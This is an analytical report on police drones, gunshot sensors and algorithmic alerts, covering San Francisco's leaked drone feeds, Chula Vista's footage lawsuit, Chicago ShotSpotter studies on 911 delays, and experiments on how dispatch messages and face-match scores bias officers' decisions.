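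The broader order would have let police fly drones in any situation where an officer might be deployed. The city's police commission resisted it in September 2026, then advanced an amended version, 5 to 1, in October. *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that the new version bars "general surveillance," allows flights for "public safety," and requires a warrant to look deliberately into a home. The order still needed the supervisors' approval. A patrol could easily count as "public safety," so whether the ban applies may depend on which label an officer chooses. Police elsewhere in California are also seeking to use drones on everyday patrols, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

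### What the leaked footage showed

In June 2026, two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, came across a web address where anyone could watch live video from five San Francisco police drones. DroneXL (2026) reported that the address had been open for about six months and also exposed the drones' locations and the names and email addresses of six pilots. The researchers gave what they had recorded to WIRED.

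The police and the drone's maker, Skydio, each described the leak in a way that put the fault elsewhere. The department said that unauthorized people had "improperly obtained" the link, according to *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (Bopp, 2026). Skydio said its customers decide how long a link works and whether viewers need a PIN. If so, somebody in the department set up a link that stayed open for months without a PIN, and the department should answer for that. But Skydio also chose to let its customers stream police video without a PIN.

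The researchers had captured 48 hours of the program's activity, including more than three hours of flight video. WIRED shared it with Jay Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, who compared it with the official flight logs. Such logs can rarely be checked against video. Police had categorized one flight as "Criminal Investigation" but gave its purpose as "Check on Well-Being." The department says it authorizes drones only for active criminal investigations, vehicle pursuits and training. A well-being check doesn't clearly fit any of these, but the category made the flight look authorized.

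In another video, a drone followed two men in a car around the city and zoomed in through the open sunroof, close enough to see the passenger's phone screen. The men parked, took a basketball out of the trunk and walked to the courts. Police had logged the flight as a plainclothes investigation of a suspicious person in a vehicle. Stanley admits that he began to find the men suspicious himself. Unlike the drone in the lighter case, which corrected a false report, this one gave viewers several minutes to interpret a search for parking as a sign of guilt.

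Many of the flights seemed to accomplish nothing, according to Stanley, a longtime critic of these programs, though he concedes that some were for training and that finding nothing can save an officer a trip. Two days of video also can't establish how often flights are useful. The footage is stronger evidence about privacy. San Francisco's drones recorded furniture and people through apartment windows as they flew past. Oceanside points its drones' cameras at the sky on the way to a call, and Chula Vista points them at the horizon on the way back, but in a city with tall buildings, a camera aimed at the horizon often faces people's homes.

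### New triggers and new functions

A program can expand when something new triggers a flight or when the same equipment starts to collect more data. The table lists five such changes, including San Francisco's patrols.

| Change | Who approved it | Did the original approval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista launches drones from live 911 audio | Apparently the police chief | Probably, since the drones were for answering calls |
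| San Francisco flies drones on patrol | The department, then the supervisors afterward | Not according to the public defender |
| Los Angeles flies drones over protests | Unclear; the police commission approved funding | Unclear |
| Flock drones read license plates | The department that switches the feature on | Perhaps not, if officials didn't know of the feature |
| San Francisco's public works department uses drones to catch illegal dumping | The Board of Supervisors | No, so the department sought approval first |

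In Chula Vista, an officer can listen to 911 calls as they come in and launch a drone before the dispatcher has finished taking the details. The department lists the listening software and the drones together as part of the chief's public safety initiative. The flights serve the same purpose as before, but officers launch them with less information. If a caller screams and hangs up, the officer has a reason to hurry but knows little else. The department used to log such calls as an "unknown problem," and Molina says some residents took that to mean it wasn't a big deal.

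Los Angeles started its drone program in June 2025. IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* reports that the city's published flight data revealed police drone flights over demonstrations. The money came partly from a $1.8 million grant for fighting retail theft and partly from a $2.1 million donation through a police foundation, which the police commission approved unanimously in February 2026. Funding drones to fight retail theft doesn't settle whether police may use them to film protests. San Diego's police also monitor events from the air, including Pride and Comic-Con, but they list these events in an annual report, so residents can at least object.

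A drone's equipment can change with less public notice than its flight policy. A vice president of Flock Safety, which makes plate readers and police drones, told potential customers that its drones are "flying LPR (license plate reader) cameras as well." A city that buys a drone for emergencies may therefore also get one that can log the cars it passes on the way. EFF doubts that all the local officials who approve the purchases know this. Not every Flock drone runs the feature, and police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to turn it on later, when the council may no longer have a purchase to vote on.

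The use of gunshot microphones could expand in the same way. If a vendor updated its software to detect screams as well as shots, the microphones would look the same and the contract might not change. Screams are much more common than gunshots and have many more innocent explanations, so the system would produce different kinds of false alerts. It would also now be designed to pick up human voices. A city could prevent this by approving the sounds a system may detect, instead of approving the microphones.

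Private use would be harder to control. California's approval law applies to police departments, so it wouldn't require a shopping center to get the city council's consent before flying its own drone after suspected shoplifters. If the shopping center then sent the video to police, they would benefit from a drone that no council had considered. Data sharing can also go unnoticed, as when Chula Vista unwittingly gave immigration agencies data from its plate readers for three years from 2017, according to inewsource.

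San Francisco's supervisors, by contrast, approved the use of drones against illegal dumping before the flights it would allow, giving their final approval on June 9, 2026. Catching people who leave mattresses on the sidewalk is not an emergency, and some residents will dislike it, but voters know who is responsible for the decision.

### What the logs leave out

San Francisco publishes more data than Philadelphia, which had released no flight paths by April 2026. AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA* counts 7,481 flights in the city's data from May 2024 to June 2026, with a median length of 14 minutes. About 12% have no case number. The data give each flight's date but not its takeoff time, so a resident who saw a drone at 9 p.m. can't be sure which entry it was. Bultman's *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (2026) also found vague and missing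 entries in the records.

Chula Vista's public map is better in this respect because it gives the route, case number and a short summary for each flight. But the summary doesn't necessarily identify what prompted the launch. A flight labeled "shots fired" could follow a call from a witness, a request from an officer or an alert from a microphone. These sources differ greatly in how reliable they are and in who should be held responsible for their errors.

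The label in a flight log also stays the same if the report turns out to be false. If New York police had sent a drone to each of their 940 gunshot alerts in June 2023 and logged each flight as "shots fired," the public log would have shown 940 flights to gunfire, although police confirmed only 122 shootings. Adding the source and number of each alert, and what police found, would let the public track how often the sensors are right. Departments already have most of this information in their dispatch systems.

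A drone's route also doesn't show whom it filmed. Molina recalls residents asking why a drone had been over their yard. The department could answer that it was responding to a robbery and that the camera was probably on the mall. That may well be true, but the route can't confirm it, because a drone with a zoom lens can fly over one house while filming another. Listing the people in the footage would intrude further on their privacy, since police would first have to identify them. A log could instead record where the camera pointed and when the operator zoomed in. To check anything more, someone outside the department has to see the video.

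### The lawsuit over Chula Vista's footage

In 2021, Arturo Castañares, who publishes the San Diego newspaper La Prensa, requested all of the drone footage Chula Vista had recorded in March of that year. He wanted to check the police department's assurance that it didn't use drones to spy on residents. The city refused, arguing that every video was an investigative record and therefore exempt from California's public records law. He sued in May 2021, and a trial court sided with the city in April 2023.

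An appeals court reversed that ruling in December 2023. According to *California Supreme Court Denies Petition for Review in Police Drone Footage Case*, a summary by the law firm Best Best & Krieger, the court held that drone footage isn't automatically exempt and that the exemption depends on the footage's purpose. For example, video from a burglary investigation may stay secret, but video of a stranded driver may not. The state's highest court declined to hear the city's appeal in April 2024.

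The case then went back to the trial court, which in May 2025 ordered the city to release 25 videos from March 2021, according to DroneXL (2025). Chula Vista again asked the California Supreme Court to review the case, saying in its *Statement on the Matter of Arturo Castañares* that it wanted to protect residents' privacy and get clearer guidance. The court refused in August 2025, leaving the case-by-case rule in place (McNabb, 2025, *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case*). The city also had to pay Castañares's legal fees, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*.

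Castañares won the legal argument, but the public gained only limited access to drone footage. Chula Vista averaged about 350 flights a month from 2022 to early 2024. If March 2021 was similar, the 25 videos cover less than a tenth of that month's flights, and getting them took four years. The footage released under the rule also tends to be the least useful for his purpose. If an officer used a drone to spy on someone, the flight would probably be logged as an investigation, and the city could argue that the video was exempt.

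The city's privacy concern is still fair. San Francisco's leak exposed people during arrests and inside their homes, and routinely publishing every video would do the same. But police groups supported Chula Vista for other reasons. CBS 8 quotes a letter to the state supreme court in which Los Angeles County's police chiefs argued that departments can combine drone footage with plate readers and enhance it with face recognition. Chula Vista had told its residents that it would not use the footage that way.

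Stanley suggests that independent researchers or police oversight officials watch drone operations from the original call to the end of the flight and report how many were useful. They could also check the stated reason for each flight against the video, as he did with San Francisco's leaked flights, without publishing footage of the inside of people's homes. The police would have to give them access, either voluntarily or because the city required it.

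## Field studies of what mandatory dispatch does to policing

Flight logs and audits record what police did, but not what they would have done without the drone or the sensor. Researchers estimate that by comparing places that have gunshot detection with similar places that don't. Chicago is the most useful city for this because it extended its sensors to 12 of its 22 police districts at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, and Mayor Brandon Johnson switched them all off in September 2024.

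### Slower answers to other 911 calls

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that after Chicago police districts got gunshot sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to 911 calls about something other than gunfire. Officers arrived at these calls 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

In a longer draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used records of about 3.6 million urgent 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. They compared the change in response times after a district's sensors went live with the change over the same period in districts without sensors. This difference-in-differences design controls for anything that affected the whole city equally. For all urgent calls, including those about gunfire, dispatchers took 64 seconds longer to find a free officer, and officers arrived 104 seconds later. The average arrival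 time was about 13 minutes.

Officers probably arrived later because they were busy with alerts. Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, typically three officers for 20 minutes each time, which took around 75 hours of police time daily. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, the sensors delayed arrivals by 17%, compared with 8% on better-staffed days. During the morning and early afternoon shift, which had the fewest alerts, officers arrived almost as quickly as before.

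The effect may be smaller than it appears. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that Chicago police received 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls a month in 2024 but only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without a matching 911 call. The 75 hours are also only about half a percent of the hours officers worked in the covered districts, though not all of those officers answer calls.

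A small extra workload can cause long waits if officers have almost no spare time. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time that officers are busy. Going from 95% busy to 95.5% lengthens the wait by about 12%, compared with only 2% for going from 50% to 50.5%. This fits the finding that delays were worst when staffing was thin, but 12% is only about half of the measured delay in dispatching.

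Within the study's covered districts, each additional alert in a day delayed the average arrival by eight seconds. A typical covered district had six alerts a day, which would account for 48 seconds, less than half of the 104-second delay. The alerts probably did slow police down, but something else that changed in those districts may account for part of the delay. Topper and Ferrazares checked the most obvious candidate, the new district centers where police analysts handled the alerts, and the result held. They lacked arrival times for 45% of calls but had dispatch times, which show a larger percentage delay.

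The estimate combines the effect of the sensors with the effect of requiring officers to go to every alert. If dispatchers had been free to hold an alert while a 911 caller was waiting, the delay might have been much smaller.

### Why nobody answers for the delay

Suppose the vendor's reviewer labels a sound correctly, the dispatcher follows the order, and officers find shell casings. Anyone who reviews that alert will conclude that the system worked. But a woman across the district who called about a violent ex-boyfriend waits a little longer because those officers are busy. Her call record shows a slow response but doesn't include the alert.

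Each alert also delays individual calls by too little for any caller to notice. It adds eight seconds to the wait for each of the 70 or so urgent calls in a district that day, or about nine minutes altogether, so the losses are visible only in the totals. Officers made an arrest on about 3% of urgent calls, so a 9% drop would mean roughly two fewer arrests a day across the covered districts. Officers also reported more often that they had found nobody at the scene.

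Better microphones wouldn't solve this, because a true alert occupies officers at least as long as a false one. The earlier formula for when police should respond therefore needs another term. Let D be the harm that a dispatch causes by delaying other calls. Police incur D whether or not the alert is right, so they should respond only if

pM ≥ (1 − p)F + D, or p ≥ (F + D)/(F + M).

In the earlier example, a false dispatch of armed officers did 20 units of harm and a missed shooting did 100. If D is 10, the probability of gunfire needed to justify sending officers rises from 17% to 25%. D is small on a quiet morning and large on a busy Saturday night, so the right threshold changes during the day, but a mandatory dispatch rule stays the same.

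The people who can answer for this harm are the police chief, who writes the dispatch rule and assigns officers, and the officials who buy sensors without funding the extra work. Topper and Ferrazares estimate very roughly that Chicago would need 36% more officers to eliminate the delay in arrivals. A city could at least publish response times for other urgent calls in each district and let dispatchers hold alerts when those times pass a set limit. Chicago's requirements for a replacement system include 95% accuracy and a report to police within 60 seconds, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), which mentions no limit on delays to other callers.

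### Gun crime, evidence and faster arrivals

Most studies with a comparison group find that the sensors don't reduce shootings. A reduction might have justified slower responses to other calls. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a report to the US Justice Department, present new results and review older studies of St. Louis (Mares and Blackburn), 68 large counties (Doucette and colleagues) and Philadelphia (Ratcliffe and colleagues). They also review a more favorable study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina (Mares and Buettner).

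| Study | Comparison | Period | Gun violence | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connealy and colleagues, Chicago | Covered districts and a weighted blend of districts not yet covered | 2008–2019 | No measurable change | Police recovered 11% more guns |
| Piza and colleagues, Kansas City | Covered streets and a weighted blend of other streets | Sensors from October 2012; data to 2019 | No measurable change | 30% more ballistic evidence; 22% fewer calls about shots |
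| Mares and Blackburn, St. Louis | Covered neighborhoods and similar ones | 2008 installation, 2013 expansion, 2016 suspension | No change in violent crime | About 30% fewer calls about shots |
| Doucette and colleagues, 68 counties | Counties with and without sensors | 1999–2016 | No measurable change in gun homicides | No measurable change in murder or weapons arrests |
| Ratcliffe and colleagues, Philadelphia | 17 camera sites with sensors and 17 without, partly chosen at random | 8 months | No significant rise in confirmed gun crimes | Police responses to gunfire up 259% near the sensors |
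| Mares and Buettner, Winston-Salem | Covered area and a comparison area | August 2021 to January 2024 | Down about 24% | Faster dispatch to gunfire |

The county study is the weakest evidence that sensors have no effect, because sensors usually cover only a few square miles. If a tenth of a county's gun homicides happened in the covered area and the sensors prevented a fifth of those, the county's total would fall by 2%, which would be hard to detect. Philadelphia's trial has the strongest design but used another vendor's sensors, so its 259% figure may not apply to ShotSpotter.

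The choice of comparison group can change the result. Connealy and colleagues found no effect on shootings in Chicago, but Piza and colleagues, an overlapping team, estimated that covered areas had about 16 more fatal shootings and 78 more nonfatal ones than their comparison streets. This difference probably reflects poor matching rather than an effect of the microphones, since Chicago put them in its most violent districts, which had about 80% of the city's fatal shootings from 2017 to 2019, and the remaining streets were too different.

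The same problem could make sensors look helpful elsewhere. Besides the Winston-Salem result, Mares found 46% fewer gun assaults in covered parts of Cincinnati. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* reports that an evaluation of St. Louis County by the Policing Project (2023) at New York University found a significant drop in gun violence, and notes that the project receives funding from ShotSpotter. These results deserve some weight, especially since Mares also reported no drop in violent crime in St. Louis. Sensors may help in smaller cities with officers to spare, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

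Residents' calls about gunfire fell in St. Louis and Kansas City, but violent gun crime didn't, so people may have called less because they relied on the microphones to alert police.

Studies are more consistent in finding that officers recover more shell casings and guns when sensors alert them, partly because the alerts give a more precise location. In Kansas City, officers stopped their cars an average of 36 meters from the reported spot after an alert and 55 meters after a call about shots fired. In Chicago, police were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in an area covered by sensors. But Piza and colleagues found no increase in the share of shootings that police solved in either city.

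Police also usually reach gunfire sooner after an alert. In Durham, North Carolina, the median response time improved by about 1.2 minutes more in the three-square-mile pilot area than in the rest of the city, according to SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, which summarizes the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024). Piza and colleagues tracked patrol cars by GPS and found that officers going to reports of shots arrived about two minutes sooner after an alert in Kansas City, but only ten seconds sooner in Chicago. Their times start when a car comes within 500 meters of the scene, so they exclude the wait for a free officer.

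A rule that gives every alert top priority can speed up responses to gunfire while slowing responses to everything else, because it moves gunfire toward the front of the line and other callers back.

### Chicago after the shutdown

Researchers can use Chicago's shutdown of ShotSpotter as a natural experiment. WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025) reports an analysis by Rob Vargas and David Hackett of the University of Chicago. Homicides in police beats that used to have sensors were about 32% lower between January 1 and September 22, 2025, than in the same period of 2024.

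This disproves the warning that ending the contract would bring a wave of killings, but it can't show that the shutdown did no harm. Murders were falling across the United States at the time, and Chicago was also expanding its violence prevention programs, so homicides might have fallen further with the sensors on. Suppose a group of beats had 300 homicides before the shutdown and 204 after it, a drop of 32%. If there would have been only 195 with the sensors on, the shutdown led to nine more deaths despite the drop.

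The citywide drop of 28% is not a very useful comparison for the 32%, because it includes the formerly covered beats. If those beats had about 80% of the city's homicides, as they did of its fatal shootings in earlier years, homicides elsewhere must have fallen by only about 12%, much less than in the formerly covered beats. That is mildly reassuring about the shutdown, but the prevention programs focused on violent areas, so the rest of the city is a poor guide to what would have happened in those beats had coverage continued.

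*Chicago After Shotspotter*, from Vargas's UChicago Justice Project, reports that police in beats that lost ShotSpotter answered urgent calls unrelated to gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. That was about twice the improvement in other beats. Johnson cited the analysis as proof that his policies were working.

SoundThinking, City Journal and others rightly objected that this compares spring and summer with fall and winter, when police get fewer calls. SoundThinking's month-by-month breakdown is even more damaging to the comparison, because it shows that the covered beats had already caught up with the others by July 2024, two months before the microphones were turned off.

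The Justice Project's page compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which avoids the seasonal problem. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the formerly covered beats and 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about 76 seconds, although SoundThinking asserts that a year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect. The difference is fairly close to the 104-second delay that Topper and Ferrazares measured when the sensors were introduced. It is only modest support for their finding, because the project gives no margin of error and other changes could have improved response times in the same beats.

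The analysis excludes calls about gunshots, because police data didn't always show whether an alert or a caller had reported them, so it can't measure what the city lost without the sensors. "What about when there are no calls?" Peter Chico, an alderman and former police officer who wants the sensors back, asked WTTW News.

### Help for people who have been shot

The best evidence for Chico's view comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an op-ed published just before the shutdown, along with the code behind its results. The Crime Lab, which is separate from Vargas's project, compared shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with and without sensors, where the neighborhoods should be similar. After the sensors went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the covered side, against an overall rate of 17%,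 according to an editorial in the Star Tribune.

Applied to the 2,124 shootings in covered districts in 2023, a 4-point difference means about 85 lives a year. The Crime Lab put the chance that the technology saves that many at roughly three in four, which is far short of the certainty researchers normally require. SoundThinking repeats this caution in an appendix but omits it from the main text, where it says the system contributes to saving about 85 people a year. Even with this uncertainty, a mayor who switches off the sensors should have to explain how he weighed the possible loss of 85 lives a year.

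Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, so any benefit would have to come from police arriving sooner to give first aid or drive the victim to a hospital. Research in Camden, New Jersey, makes this plausible. According to Piza and colleagues, Goldenberg and colleagues studied 627 Camden shootings and found that police drove the victim to the hospital in 36% of cases with an alert but only 4% of those reported through 911. But victims in the two groups were about equally likely to die. If Camden's death rate was similar to Chicago's, a study would need about 1,250 victims in each group to reliably detect a 4-point difference, so the Camden result doesn't refute the Crime Lab's.

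The news site CWB Chicago has counted 81 cases since the shutdown in which police found a shooting victim late, and 58% of those victims died, according to a Particle News summary of other outlets' reporting. In one case, callers reported shots at about 2:27 a.m., but officers didn't find the victim until about 4:15. An alert with a precise location might have led them to him sooner, but it is unclear whether he would have survived. The summary gives no count of late discoveries before the shutdown, though some must have happened. Victims who can't call for help are also more likely to die, with or without sensors.

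The September 2024 shutdown allows a better test. If the sensors were saving lives, the 4-point gap at the district borders should have closed afterward. Researchers could repeat the Crime Lab's comparison using shootings since then, but they might need several years of data to be confident in the result.

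## Experiments on how people act on alerts

Experiments can show how an alert changes what a single officer does on arrival, because researchers put people in the same situation and vary only the message. Field studies can't show this because they compare whole districts. Experiments also test the common assurance, which Green doubts, that a false alert from a detection system does limited harm because a person still decides what to do about it.

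### When the radio says "gun"

Dispatch priming occurs when what officers hear on the way to a call influences what they think they see when they arrive. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested this effect on 306 active officers from 18 agencies in two states. The officers had an average of 11 years of experience.

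According to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, each officer, armed with a laser training pistol, faced a blank simulator screen and heard a radio call about a possible trespasser peering into the windows of a house. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. Taylor randomly gave the others one of two updates, that the man appeared to be holding a gun or talking on a cell phone. A video then showed a man with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out either a phone, which he pointed as if to film, or a handgun. About half the officers saw each version.

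| Update on the way | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| None | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a cell phone | 6% | 100% |

Only about 50 officers in each row saw the phone, so the percentages are rough. The measured gap between the top two rows is 34 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 52. Even a 16-point gap would mean about one more mistaken shooting in every six such encounters.

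The false gun message more than doubled mistaken shootings. A true one did not increase correct shootings, because every officer fired at the armed man regardless of the message, but it may have led officers to fire sooner. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man pulled out a gun, though he did not formally measure the delay. Such a delay could get an officer killed, so departments have a good reason to pass on reports of weapons.

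In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, Taylor rejects the idea that officers simply put their own safety first. His results support him, because officers who cared only about safety would not have held their fire 94% of the time after hearing about a phone. They seem to have used the message to work out what the man was holding, which helped when the message was accurate.

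The officers didn't realize they were doing this. In Inlander's *Study*, a newspaper interview, Taylor said that officers usually explained their decision by how the man pulled the object from his pocket, and that none mentioned the dispatch information. An investigator who relies on an officer's account of a shooting may therefore never learn that an alert contributed to it. The department would need to preserve as evidence the exact words of the alert and what the dispatcher added.

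The figures don't measure how often officers would shoot in the real world. Nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and officers in a firearms simulator probably expect to need their weapon, which may be why 28% of the control group shot a man with a phone. Real danger could make officers more careful or more reliant on the warning. But all three groups used the same simulator, so the simulator can't explain the differences between them.

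The experiment most closely resembles alerts from weapon-detection cameras, which flag a particular person. At Kenwood High School near Baltimore, for example, one mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. A gunshot sensor gives a location but no description of a suspect. Taylor's results don't show whether officers responding to a sensor alert would suspect everyone they meet there, or suspect each person less because the alert didn't identify anyone.

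### Why other experiments find smaller effects

Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, found a much weaker effect. They showed 51 officers and 102 students photographs of men holding a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet. Participants had about two-thirds of a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot." Half the time, a message beforehand said the man was armed, which was true 75% of the time. Without a weapon message, 25% of the men were armed.

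Officers and students together mistakenly shot 20.2% of unarmed men after a false "armed" message, compared with 14.7% without one. The message also helped, because participants failed to shoot 15.9% of armed men when it warned them and 22.0% when it didn't. If p is the share of "armed" messages that are true, and both errors are equally bad, the message reduces total errors only if

6.1p ≥ 5.5(1 − p), or p ≥ 47%.

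This is only an illustration, partly because participants had learned that no message meant the man was probably unarmed. But it shows why officers need to know the precision of weapon alerts to judge how to respond. The same message can prevent mistakes if 75% of alerts are correct and cause them if only 20% are.

Any of several differences between the studies could explain why Johnson and colleagues found a smaller effect than Taylor did. Johnson and colleagues warned participants that the weapon messages would generally, but not always, be correct. Their participants also judged at least 160 pictures each and learned after each one whether they had been right, whereas Taylor's officers faced a single man whose hand was hidden until the last moment.

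A virtual-reality test with 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of them in law enforcement, found no significant priming effect. This is weak evidence against Taylor's result, because with about 19 people in each of its four groups, the test had roughly a 40% chance of missing an effect that large.

Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, found that in simulators the threat stated by dispatch influenced the decision to use force more than the suspect's race did. In the photograph task, where every message correctly gave the man's race in advance, neither officers nor students shot unarmed Black men significantly more often than unarmed white men. This doesn't rule out bias on the street, where alerts often don't describe the suspect.

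Gillooly (2019) argues that a high-priority dispatch sends more cars, makes officers drive faster and prepares them for danger. A later finding from real calls, quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), is that officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental health or public assault call as high priority at the scene if dispatch had done so. Coding a call is very different from firing a gun, but the finding suggests that officers often keep the dispatcher's label after seeing the situation themselves. Chicago's dispatch order gave every ShotSpotter alert high priority, so it may have determined how officers approached the scene as well as whether they went.

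### Following every alert, or only the ones that fit

Officials who receive advice from software can fail in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the software's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the output only when it fits what the official already believes, including stereotypes.

*'Just like I thought'*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, describes work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc as a first experimental test of automation bias among public decision-makers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed Dutch participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were not more inclined to follow the algorithm. When the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more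 likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this was equally true of human and algorithmic advice. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, so publicity about such bias may reduce it.

Selten and colleagues tested 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 short scenarios online. In each one, an officer chose between two places to intercept fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. After an ATM robbery, for example, officers expected the robbers to take the highway, so only the place near the highway matched their professional judgment. The researchers randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether the recommendation included a reason.

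Officers rated their trust in the system's advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice matched their judgment and 4.7 when it didn't. Advice that didn't match averaged 5.0 when it came with an explanation, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Even the least trusted advice scored above the midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

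The evidence about what officers did is weaker still. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, but this result barely reached statistical significance. Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the officers or scenarios might explain the link. The analysis also left out a group that had received no recommendation, so the results can't show how often the system changed anyone's mind.

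These officers seem much more independent than Taylor's, but their task was different. They knew from experience how robbers escape, and nobody was rushing them. An officer who hears "gun" on the way to an unfamiliar address has no comparable knowledge to check the message against, and may have under a second to act.

Selective adherence can be hard to notice because it may reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a system sends 50 false alerts from a neighborhood that dispatchers consider dangerous and 50 from one they consider quiet. Dispatchers with complete automation bias send officers to all 100. Dispatchers who reject 10% of the false alerts from the first neighborhood and 60% from the second send officers to 45 in the first and 20 in the second. An audit of the total would show a 35% improvement, even though residents of the first neighborhood receive more than twice as many false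 dispatches as residents of the second. To detect this disparity, a department would need to record both accepted and declined alerts by neighborhood.

### Checking a face match

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) shows that information beside the pictures can change how similar two faces look, even when a reviewer can see both. Psychologists at Towson University in Maryland asked 149 people to compare a suspect's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates that a recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates were actually lookalikes, all presumably innocent.

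In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated their similarity to the robber at 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 out of 7, respectively, and almost three-quarters of participants identified one of the three as the robber. In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the crime, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often misidentified the man described as having committed similar crimes.

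Some of that information would be relevant in a real investigation, since a man in prison couldn't have robbed anyone outside. But it also changed how people saw the faces, so an investigator could count a criminal record twice, once openly and once by seeing a stronger resemblance.

The participants were members of the public who were paid $2.65 each, and most did badly on a test of whether they had paid attention. Experts may do better, but the way a computer presents results can influence them too. The Towson researchers cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners received computer search results in random order. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match.

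Reviewers also overrule the system when it is right. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people matched faces better with help from a simulated face recognition system, but never as well as the system did alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and rejected many of its correct answers. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) similarly suggests that human ability could limit the accuracy of the whole system when faces are low-resolution.

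Officers on the street can also check a person's identity, but only after stopping them. Officers using live face recognition tended to approach the people it flagged even when the match was wrong, which the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray call a "presumption to intervene", according to Computer Weekly. This finding comes from observing real deployments, without a control group, but Shaun Thompson's stop in London is consistent with it.

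### Which changes to alerts have support

Leaving out the word "gun" until someone has confirmed it is the change with the most direct support. In Taylor's experiment, officers who received no weapon update made fewer than half as many mistaken shootings as those who heard a false one. Taylor thinks it unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold a report of a weapon. That is persuasive when a witness has seen a weapon, but less so when the only source is an unchecked camera alert. Correcting a false alert could help even more, since the rate of mistaken shootings was 6% after an accurate message about a phone. A monitoring center that cancels an alert therefore has to tell the officers as well as close the case on its own screen.

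Stating uncertainty in alerts is sensible but has little experimental support so far. Taylor's update said that the man only "appeared" to have a gun, and 62% of officers still shot him. A message such as "camera alert, unconfirmed; 8 in 10 are false" might work better because it gives officers the false-alarm rate. If it cut mistaken shootings from 62% to 45%, researchers would need about 130 officers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also show some officers a real gun and time their shots, in case the new wording slows them down.

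For face matches, the evidence favors hiding the confidence score and any biographical information until the reviewer has compared the faces. Some fingerprint examiners already recommend removing scores and shuffling the computer's list. In tests with identity cards, people's tendency to accept a match apparently disappeared when researchers removed the personal details. This support is indirect, because evidence that a score distorts judgment doesn't prove that showing it later leads to better final decisions.

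Even when the score is hidden, someone reviewing a live alert knows that the system found a match, because otherwise there would be nothing to review. A department could mix in pairs of faces that the system had rejected, and a gunshot detection company could mix in sounds that its software had labeled as fireworks. This would take more staff time, but it would show how often each reviewer approves pairs or sounds that the system had rejected.

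Explaining a tool's advice has had poor results in experiments. The Dutch officers didn't trust explained advice significantly more. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a crime prediction tool on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions, and no version helped people judge when to trust the tool. A vendor that adds reasons to each alert may therefore make it more convincing without helping anyone spot errors.

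More time probably helps with split-second decisions. Taylor recommends tactics that let officers evaluate a situation before they must decide whether to shoot, although his experiment didn't vary the time available. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had longer to respond gathered more evidence before pressing a button. But time alone isn't enough, because participants in the Towson experiment could look at the faces for as long as they liked.

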